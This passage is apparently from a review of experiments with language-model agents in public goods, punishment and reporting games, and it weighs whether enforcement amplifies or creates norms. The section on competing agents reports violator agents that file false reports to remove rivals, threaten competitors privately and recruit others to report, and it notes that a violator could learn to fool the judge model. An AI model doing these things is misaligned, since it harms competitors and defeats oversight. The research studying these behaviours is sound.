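| Luna, own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| Luna, own and group earnings | (−1.5%) | −12.4% |
| Luna, group earnings first | (−2.0%) | (−3.5%) |
| Haiku, own earnings | (+3.7%) | −4.5% |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | (+0.8%) | −6.1% |
| Haiku, group earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Without the scripted free rider, disclosure clearly helped in one case and clearly did harm in another. With the free rider, earnings fell significantly under disclosure in five of the six cases. Luna members could now see a player contribute nothing, pay a single point and mostly avoid punishment. Under leaders who did not put the group first, they contributed about half as much as they had without disclosure. Their offers to the leader rose at least ninefold, from a very low level.

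Haiku members also contributed less under two of the three kinds of leader, even though they rarely copied the payments. Seeing a free rider seems to have been enough to discourage them, as it often is for human conditional cooperators. Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much a group would lose if one member stopped contributing and the others didn't change their behavior. With disclosure, the actual loss was larger by 11 to 17 percent of the group's earnings. Without disclosure, the extra loss was never more than 9 percent, and Haiku groups whose leader put the group first lost slightly less than calculated.

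These results do not show that publishing bribes is harmful in itself. Without disclosure, the agents could not see what other members contributed, so disclosure revealed free riding as well as corruption, and Baltaji and Varshney acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. The agents also knew which player had done what, and kept the same leader throughout the game. In the human experiment, contributions and bribes were anonymous and the leader could change every round. Any of these differences might explain why transparency helped people more.

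In both experiments, members learned about the corruption but gained no power to stop it, since they could not remove a leader who took payments. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws*, point to openness about enforcement instead. They find that anti-bribery laws deter people effectively only if authorities widely publicise their enforcement, because potential offenders need to know how willing the authorities are to act. But an authority can publicise only the enforcement it carries out, and Luna leaders usually let free riders off lightly if they paid.

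## Language models playing the punishment game

In Baltaji and Varshney's games, only the leader could fine anyone. In other experiments, any AI agent could punish any other, as the students in the sixteen cities could. Punishment has seldom raised contributions in these experiments, though most used small or outdated models.

### The sixteen-city game with Qwen agents

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the sixteen-city game on six models from Qwen 2.5, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model, which played ten rounds under the original payoff rules. Each condition had 24 groups, to match the student sample from St. Gallen.

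The table shows average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens. The targeting slope is the extra punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive slope means the agents punished high contributors more.

| Parameters (billions) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | +0.62 |
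| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The Qwen agents contributed slightly less with punishment at every model size. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Part of this contrast arises because people contribute less and less over ten rounds without punishment, so punishment can help just by stopping the decline. The Qwen agents' contributions mostly held steady or rose without punishment, though they still had plenty of room to rise further, especially for the largest model. Teo gives no margins of error for the effects of punishment on the agents, and the two smallest effects could easily be due to chance.

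Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. The largest model did the opposite, yet its agents contributed no more than they did without punishment.

### Why the largest model gained nothing

Teo does not state the units of the slope, so it is unclear whether the largest model passed the threshold of 0.2 punishment points per token, above which contributing pays. If the slope is in points, each extra token contributed averted 0.25 points, which saved the agent 0.75 tokens at a cost of 0.6, so contributing paid slightly. If the slope is in tokens taken away, each contributed token saved only 0.25 tokens and contributing did not pay. For the three models with clearly positive slopes, contributing did not pay in either case, since their agents lost more by contributing than they would have without punishment.

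The agents may also not have known about the incentive. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt, the text that describes an agent's situation and asks for a decision. The prompts for choosing a contribution do not mention that others can punish. They list contributions and earnings from earlier rounds, but not punishment received. If the agents saw nothing else, they had no threat to respond to in the first round, and in later rounds they could notice punishment only as unexplained low earnings.

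The same gap weakens Teo's finding that the agents did not retaliate. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was close to zero (between −0.13 and 0.12). But the prompt for punishing others shows only the current round's contributions, so the agents could hardly have retaliated for earlier punishment. The result does suggest that language models can punish high contributors for reasons other than revenge. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters did so in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge, although the one with 7 billion initially punished low contributors more.

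Even agents who knew about the punishment might not have responded to it. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it offered about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from them, much like a human conditional cooperator. But during a real game, the models hardly adjusted to what had happened. The largest model also did not generally contribute less when told that a round was the last.

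The results also depended on the word used for punishment. Teo's main results come from prompts that called it a "deduction". When the prompt said "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model's contribution ended at 16.03 tokens, slightly above the 15.56 it contributed without punishment. When the prompt said "punishment", its contribution ended at 12.57. No word consistently produced higher contributions across the models, and the targeting slopes also varied a lot with the wording. Teo therefore treats the punishment of high contributors as a result that needs replication.

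Some answers were unreadable, and the software counted them as zero punishment, so the agents may have tried to punish more than the data show. These zeros could also flatten the slopes, although they correctly record that the targets lost nothing.

### Other tests of the same game

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a nearly identical game on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from several companies, and most were small. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Heavy punishment may have driven contributions down, or agents may have punished more as contributions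 fell.

In the typical model, each agent assigned 2.5 punishment points per round. Each point destroys 4 tokens, so the group lost 10 tokens per agent. Moving from no contributions to full contributions gains only 12 tokens per agent. Punishment at this rate would therefore cancel most of the gain even if it achieved full contributions.

In the game without punishment, four models were contributing at least 97 percent of their tokens by the end, so punishment could do little to raise their contributions. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. One contributed all its tokens in every round and the other always contributed half, so neither had any free riders to punish.

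Punishment can raise contributions among language-model agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a game in which agents punished low contributors, who then gave more. Contributions stayed higher after the punishment stopped. This is an example of a successful replication, so it doesn't show how often punishment succeeds.

Results from a single prompt deserve particular caution. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested five behavioural rules in a public goods simulation, using 268 combinations of model and wording. One rule gave agents a dislike of inequality, and wordings of it that were intended to be equivalent could push the outcome in opposite directions. Other rules had more consistent effects, so the problem does not invalidate every such experiment, but a study needs to test many wordings to show whether its result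 holds across them.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Agents might make better use of punishment if they can choose their institution. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which most people eventually moved to the group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. As in the original experiment, they chose between the same groups each round, and punishments and rewards had the same effects.

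The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. An agent earned 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary models* | | | | |
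| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
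| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Ordinary models contributed 69 to 94 percent of their tokens, and reasoning models 27 to 63 percent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. One of o1-mini's explanations for giving nothing was that this would maximise its own payoff. But across the three versions of o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The high-effort version and o1-preview were each run only once.

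Earnings showed the opposite pattern. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens per round under the payoff rules, but they earned 37.0. They would have earned more if they had all contributed nothing and neither punished nor rewarded one another. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the difference.

All the models used rewards more often than punishment, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Among the ordinary models, this may be because no agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which left few low contributors to punish. The group with sanctions may therefore have done little to produce these models' high contributions. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o despite choosing that group much less often, while o3-mini at medium effort always chose it and still contributed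 only about half its tokens. A group that relies on rewards might struggle if a determined free rider joined, or decline over time as Gürerk's reward-only groups did.

These early results come from models accessed between January and March 2025, and evidence from 2026 only partly updates them. Bin Tareaf included one reasoning model, but it completed too few public goods games to compare. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games. The most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative, and the models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. The newer models in Baltaji and Varshney's games faced a leader who could fine them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would use peer punishment.

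Agents also seem reluctant to propose peer punishment when they write the rules themselves. In 30 trials across three environments, including a public goods game, groups of agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) discussed what rules to adopt. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that the system or an overseer would impose, and none proposed that an agent should pay to punish another. Evolved rules did include peer punishment.

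That reluctance might be sensible. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator who guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions. A guarantee removes the opportunity to cheat, so nobody has to pay to punish cheats.

### Starting out altruistic or selfish

Researchers can test whether enforcement depends on background norms by giving agents different norms at the start. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, came closest to doing this. Their agents were villagers who fished from a shared lake. Each villager chose how hard to fish, had to eat a fixed amount to survive, and could pay to punish another villager. The villagers also proposed and voted on a community policy. They were not told how their actions would affect their long-run earnings.

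Altruistic villagers started with a principle such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with a principle such as "Take as much as you can before others do". The researchers tested all-altruistic, all-selfish and mixed villages using seven models, and ran each combination ten times. A run ended when the fish ran out, when a villager starved or after 50 rounds.

Where fish stocks recovered slowly, villages of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Villages of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting principles. Where stocks recovered quickly, villages of smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes fished too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 villages often reached the 50-round limit, especially if they started out selfish, while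 Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o villages typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting principles.

Where fish were plentiful, the choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival, compared with 2 percent for the starting norm (the mix of altruistic and selfish villagers). Where fish were scarce, the effect of the starting norm depended on the model.

It is less clear how far the starting norms persisted. At the end of each run, Gupta and colleagues measured how similar the villagers' principles were to one another and to the group's. Starting out altruistic or selfish made little difference to either measure, but both measure agreement, which can be equally high around altruistic or selfish principles. The community policies they quote changed considerably. In one example with plentiful fish, agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by recommending maximum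 effort. DeepSeek-R1's policy had fallen to 60 percent of the maximum by round 10, and GPT-4o's had by round 30.

Further tests with three of the models give some support to the creator view. Villages that voted on a policy but could not learn from one another's success lasted 38 rounds on average when they started with a selfish norm, compared with 27 across all starting norms. A bad starting norm evidently did not lead to early collapse. But these villages may have lasted longer partly because selfish villagers were less likely to starve.

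Gupta and colleagues never removed punishment for the language models, so they cannot show whether punishment worked better in altruistic villages. They did remove it after 15 rounds in a simulation with simple programmed villagers, and the fish then ran out sooner. Removing punishment partway through in both altruistic and selfish villages of language models would come much closer to settling the disagreement between the amplifier and creator views.

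### Lessons, expectations and talk

Experience can change what agents expect even when the researchers' instructions about what to value stay the same. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), agents first played short games that rewarded selfish play. Another AI model wrote lessons from those games, which the agents received before playing a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each group contained four different models.

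Groups with these lessons earned 153.6 tokens per agent, compared with 211.7 for groups with no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as considering one's options carefully, earnings rose to 251.1. The harm therefore came from the lessons, which made agents expect others to defect. In a sample of the agents' written reasoning, 62 percent showed this pessimism, compared with under 5 percent after neutral advice.

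This fits the amplifier view, because the groups with the most pessimistic expectations did badly even though they could punish. The experiment does not show how those groups would have done without punishment, so punishment could have made their results either better or worse.

Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help people, but it had mixed effects among the AI agents that Madmoun and Lahlou tested. When the group project multiplied contributions by 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but cut earnings by almost a third. The researchers say that agents that signalled they were willing to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the project multiplied contributions by 4, agents that could communicate contributed everything and earned more.

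Milder social pressure can also fail to correct free riders. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), agents rated the other members of their group. Those with poor ratings became less likely to be chosen for later groups and could eventually be excluded. Low contributors got worse ratings, but these barely changed what they gave in the next round. Group discussion had a much larger effect. Making a norm explicit, by asking agents each round what others usually gave and what they ought to give, also did more than the threat of exclusion. It raised contributions in all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10.

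*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that let models start from their own dispositions. Twelve copies of a model repeatedly chose how much to give one another, and the most successful agents passed advice to the next generation. Cooperation rose over ten generations among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but often collapsed among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. When punishment was possible, the Claude agents used it sparingly and earned somewhat more, while the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

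Enforcement thus helped the agents that were already cooperating, as the amplifier view predicts. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in many ways besides their willingness to cooperate, and copies of the same model produced different results between runs.

Prompts can also lead agents to punish those who enforce a norm. Anagnou and Salge describe another experiment, in which Horiguchi and colleagues told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating.

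### Norms that come from training

Human norms can take generations to form, but an AI agent's starting disposition comes largely from training, which a developer can change. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

Teo compared the two kinds of model in the game without punishment. Instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round and somewhat more in the second half. Instruction tuning affected first-round contributions more than any other setting did. Teo suggests that it gives models a cooperative disposition.

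Some of the difference between the instruction-tuned and base models may come from their tasks, though. Teo asked the instruction-tuned models to choose a contribution, but had the base models complete a sentence about how much a participant places in the pot. A base model predicts what a typical participant would do, which may not match how it would act as an agent.

If the effect is real, training can raise contributions without any enforcement. It does not show that enforcement works better among more cooperative agents, because Teo tested punishment only on instruction-tuned models. Those models started out more cooperative but gained nothing from punishment. Three of them also punished high contributors more, so training that makes agents generous does not necessarily teach them whom to punish. The students in Melbourne, by contrast, contributed little without punishment but mostly punished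 low contributors.

Training might be a form of enforcement. Anagnou and Salge accept that rewarding a model for answers people prefer resembles a community rewarding people for following its norms. The model's habits remain after the rewards stop, which is the effect enforcement is supposed to have on people under the creator view. But training changes a model's parameters directly, while people can obey a rule to avoid a fine without changing their minds. Successfully training an agent to cooperate is therefore poor evidence that fining an agent or a person would have the same effect.

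Training doesn't always strengthen tendencies that models pick up from human text. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models often gave up a correct answer when everyone else in a simulated group gave a wrong one. Instruction tuning greatly reduced this conformity in two families of models and slightly reduced it in two others. Agents that conform less might be harder to mislead, but they might also be less likely to adopt a group's good norms.

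A prompt can also override a model's trained disposition to cooperate. Bin Tareaf found that two models that always cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar conflict of interests, completely stopped cooperating when the prompt gave them a self-interested character. A company could easily write such a prompt for an agent that negotiates on its behalf, and would then have more influence over the background norm than the developer who trained the model.

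Training also produces more uniform results than human upbringing does. In most of these experiments, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. Such a group may lack the minority of generous punishers who started the migration to sanctions in Gürerk's experiment, or it may consist entirely of agents who punish too much. Developers could add a few agents trained to punish only free riders, but the others would still have to notice the punishment and change their behaviour.

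## False reports among competing AI agents

In the Qwen games, an agent could gain nothing by punishing a cooperator. But competing agents can benefit from punishing a rule-follower, because removing a rival leaves more customers or resources for the rest. In July 2026, researchers tested what competing agents do when they can report one another for breaking rules.

### Three competitions

Half of the agents in each simulation were rule-followers and half were violators. In the first setting, agents advertised products on social media, and 64 simulated users each picked a favourite post. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and five simulated users voted for the better answer. In the third, agents fished from a shared lake and kept what they caught. The researchers adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of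 conduct for fisheries.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent could report any number of other agents, giving a reason for each report. In the simplest version, the system removed every reported agent for the rest of the run. The remaining agents saw who had been removed, but not who had reported them.

The researchers created violators in two ways. They made some by fine-tuning a Qwen model (training it further) on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, none of which concerned reporting. They prompted others to win at all costs, using three versions of the prompt: one with no mention of enforcement, one with a hint that agents could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, and one with an explicit instruction to do so.

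### Who got reported

When any report was enough to remove an agent, rule-followers disappeared almost as fast as fine-tuned violators in the advertising and chatbot settings. Most of the violators' reports in these settings were false. One planned to report a seller of speakers whose post "might be taking away potential customers from my product". Some also threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to report a third party.

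In the fishery, the same kind of violator reported mostly accurately, and the system removed violators faster than rule-followers. The payoffs may explain the difference between the fishery and the advertising contest. The lake can hold 3,000 fish and regrows by at most 225 a round, so two agents fishing at the limit of 100 each take nearly all the regrowth. Removing a heavy harvester saves far more fish for everyone else, including other heavy harvesters, than removing a restrained one. In the advertising contest, an honest rival takes users just as a dishonest one does, so a violator gains from removing either.

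The violators had the same training throughout, so norms alone can't explain why their reports protected rule-followers in one setting and harmed them in two. People respond to similar incentives. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) found that people competing for a prize undermined one another more through peer evaluations, and that competition increased effort only where there was no such undermining.

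Norms still had a large effect on false reporting. Rule-followers rarely filed false reports, even though they faced the same incentives as violators. In the fishery, violators told to win at all costs accused others indiscriminately, and their reports removed most of the agents within three rounds. Removing any agent left more fish for all the survivors, so the difference in reporting came from the agents' dispositions rather than their payoffs.

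The violators also didn't respond to the size of the incentive. Removing one rival out of 63 should help an agent less than removing one out of 15, but false reporting stayed about as common as the number of agents grew. The researchers suggest that false reporting may benefit an agent however many rivals it has, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust. The chatbot results need some caution because agents in that setting rarely thought of reporting until the researchers reminded them each round to consider both their standing and their last opponent's violations. But agents based on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like the Qwen agents in all three settings.

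In the sixteen cities, revenge was the best-supported explanation for antisocial punishment. These agents could not see who had reported them, so they could not take revenge on a particular reporter. Harming a competitor was enough reason for them to file false reports.

### Checking reports and removing false reporters

The first remedy was to check each report before acting on it. A small language model compared the accused agent's recent actions with the rules and the reason given in the report, and the system removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. Agents that made false reports could still try again. If the model wrongly upheld 5 percent of false reports and its errors were independent, 15 false reports against one agent would have a 54 percent chance of removing it. Every report also requires another check.

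The researchers then tried removing any agent whose report the judge rejected. This gets rid of agents that file many false reports, but it punishes an honest mistake as severely as a campaign of false reports against a rival. It also removes agents that report real violations the judge fails to recognise.

A penalty for false reports may also discourage honest agents from reporting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studied this in the marketplace of 18 agents where guaranteed trades did better than sanctions. One version had a court that charged 1 unit to file a complaint, paid the victim 3 if the complaint succeeded, and fined the complainant another 2 if it was false. Over 200 rounds, honest traders earned 852 units each with this court and 1,209 with no mechanism beyond communication. Ng and Shen think the fee and the fine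 deterred complaints. But an unused court should leave earnings roughly unchanged, so deterrence can't be the whole explanation. Each version was also run only once, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) takes a milder approach to false reports about illegal online content. Under Article 23, platforms must warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026) describes a related rule for organisations that national regulators accredit to report such content. They can lose this accreditation if their notices are inaccurate. In both cases, the reporter loses influence but can stay on the platform.

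### Weighting reports by reputation

Giving every report equal weight was a known weakness long before language-model agents. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) warned that users of file-sharing networks would lie to lower their opponents' reputations, and proposed that users give more weight to their own experience with people they often dealt with.

In the 2026 simulations, the researchers instead gave each agent a reputation based on its record as a reporter:

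reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the judge checks the case only when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone. After one false report, its reputation falls to 1/2, and it needs another agent's support to trigger a check. The judge's verdict changes the reputation of every agent that contributed to the case, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

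An agent can cheat this system by mixing true and false reports. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its reputation stays above 2/3 in the long run. The researchers therefore made each false report count for more than the one before. The first counts as k false reports, the second as 2k, the third as 3k:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

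If an agent has filed three valid and three false reports, its reputation with equal weighting is (2 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3 + 3) = 5/9. With escalation and k = 3, the false reports count as 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, so its reputation is 5 ÷ (3 + 3 + 18) = 5/24. The table compares these rules with one that counts every false report three times, and its last two columns follow from the same formulas.

| Weight of false reports | Reputation after 3 valid, 3 false | Valid reports needed to offset 3 false ones | Most false reports in 300 while staying at 2/3 or above |
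|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5/9 | 6 | 100 |
| Always triple | 1/3 | 18 | 42 |
| Escalating, k = 3 | 5/24 | 36 | 9 |

Escalation hurts honest agents that report often. If one in ten of an agent's reports is mistaken, its reputation drops to 0.67 after 20 reports and 0.36 after 100, and it keeps falling. This may not matter in 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would probably have to forgive old mistakes.

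Agents never learned whether the judge had upheld their reports, so escalation could not have taught unreliable reporters to be honest. It instead protected rule-followers by ignoring those reporters.

### How the mechanisms compared

The researchers scored each mechanism by how well it removed violators while sparing rule-followers. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means, roughly, that whatever share of rule-followers the mechanism had wrongly removed, it had removed twice that share of violators. The table shows averages over eight runs.

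| Setting and violators | Remove on any report | Check reports | Remove false reporters | Reputation, equal weights | Reputation, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advertising* | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Given a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
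| *Chatbots* | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Given a hint about reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| *Fishery* | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Given a hint about reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
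| Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports did better than automatic removal in eleven of the twelve cases and made no visible difference in the twelfth. It did worst in the fishery with violators told to misuse reports, where it scored 0.92, below random.

Removing false reporters worked very well with chatbots told to misuse reports, scoring 6.83, because agents that lie constantly soon reveal themselves. But with fine-tuned chatbots it scored 0.72, the lowest score in the table and worse than automatic removal. The researchers attribute the method's weaknesses to mistakes by rule-followers and the judge.

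Reputation with equal weights had its lowest score, 1.25, in the fishery where violators were told to win. Escalating reputation had its lowest score, 1.77, in the fishery where violators were given a hint, and it ranked first or second in eleven cases. In eight cases, it also used less of the judge's computing time than checking every report did. Small differences between scores mean little. When the researchers repeated the escalating version with four runs instead of eight, its score against fine-tuned advertisers rose from 2.76 to 3.40.

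These scores measure who was removed. They don't show whether the remaining agents behaved better or whether users and fishers were better off.

### The outside judge

All the remedies relied on a judge model that took no part in the competition. It saw the agents' actions but not their private reasoning, and it had nothing to gain from its verdicts. Nobody could pay it, whereas members paid the AI leaders in the bribery games. It had only 0.6 billion parameters, so even a weak judge can help a great deal if it is impartial. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated violator might learn to fool it.

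A larger model judged afterwards which agents had broken the rules, and its labels determined the scores. It missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a still stronger model identified, so some of the "rule-followers" that the mechanisms removed may have broken the rules.

*Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated town in which ten agents based on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, belonged to three organisations. One organisation ran the platform, blocked crimes and ruled on complaints. When it was honest, there were no crimes in five runs. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports against agents from the other organisations.

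The experimenters had scripted this cheating, so the totals mostly show that the script worked. Agents from the two honest organisations, whose reactions were not scripted, filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but the platform upheld none of them. These agents never proposed removing an agent of the organisation that was cheating them.

In another version, each organisation independently checked a shared record of signed actions, and no agent could commit a crime or get a false report upheld. Two of the experimenters had designed this system. It works for actions that a fixed rule can identify, such as theft, but can't determine whether an advertisement is misleading. Ng and Shen's most damaging attackers exploited a similar gap by citing real trades from the public ledger and adding claims about the traders' motives that nobody could check. These claims, together with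 a flood of bait offers, cut honest traders' earnings by 13.3 percent.

Some researchers have tried to do without a trusted judge. In peer prediction, an agent gets a larger reward when its report helps predict another agent's. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, apply the idea to communities such as Wikipedia, where it is often a matter of judgement whether someone has broken a norm. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models and proves that agents benefit from being honest if they all start with the same beliefs. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and then relaxes it.

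But honesty is only one possible equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that agents can sometimes earn as much by all giving uninformative reports. This is a serious problem when half of the agents want the other half removed. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) reports that weighting agents by their past contributions works even when most of them are hostile. However, that system handles group tasks, and one of its two measures of contribution uses a language model as judge.

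### What the simulations say about the amplifier view

Under automatic removal, agents with bad dispositions turned enforcement against those with good ones in two of the three settings, as the amplifier view predicts. Better design recovered much of the benefit without changing anyone's norms, which supports the creator view. Against fine-tuned violators, escalating reputation scored roughly twice as high as automatic removal in the advertising and chatbot settings, even though half of the population was still hostile.

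A defender of the amplifier view could reply, as with New York's parking rules, that the enforcer, here the judge, had the good norms. In addition, the other half of the population were rule-followers, some of them instructed to report any violation they saw. The researchers never varied that proportion, so nobody knows whether the mechanisms would work if only one agent in ten followed the rules, or whether they would be needed if nine in ten did.

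Ng and Shen's marketplace comes closer, because they added hostile traders as the game went on. The table shows honest traders' average earnings in each block of 50 rounds. The mediator guaranteed trades, while the regulator automatically fined and suspended traders who often cheated.

| Mechanism | No hostile traders | 18% hostile | 31% hostile | 47% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 |
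| Mediator | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 |
| Complaint court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 |

The regulator made no difference when everyone was honest, but raised earnings by 36 units when almost half the traders were hostile. The mediator's advantage also grew, from 41 units to 124. Both results are the opposite of what the amplifier view predicts. Peer sanctions cut earnings by about 40 percent whatever the share of hostile traders. But each version was run only once, with the hostile share rising over time, so experience may explain part of the change. The hostile traders were also scripted to cheat on trades, not to misuse the court or the sanctions.

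A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could run each of the three competitions with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent rule-followers, keeping the total number of agents the same. At each level, they would compare no enforcement, automatic removal and escalating reputation across many runs and several models. They could also assign norms to populations at random, which isn't possible when comparing cities.

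They would also need to vary the judge. One version could keep the impartial outside model, and another could use a jury of competing agents, whose norms would worsen along with the population's. If enforcement helped at every level of civic norms with the outside judge but failed at low levels with the jury, good norms would matter mainly among those who decide guilt. If it failed at low levels with both, the amplifier view would have much stronger support.

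The researchers should measure violations and earnings as well as removals. Halfway through some runs, they could switch enforcement off and bring back the removed agents. If violators then broke fewer rules than similar agents that had never been subject to enforcement, enforcement would have changed their behaviour as well as keeping them out.
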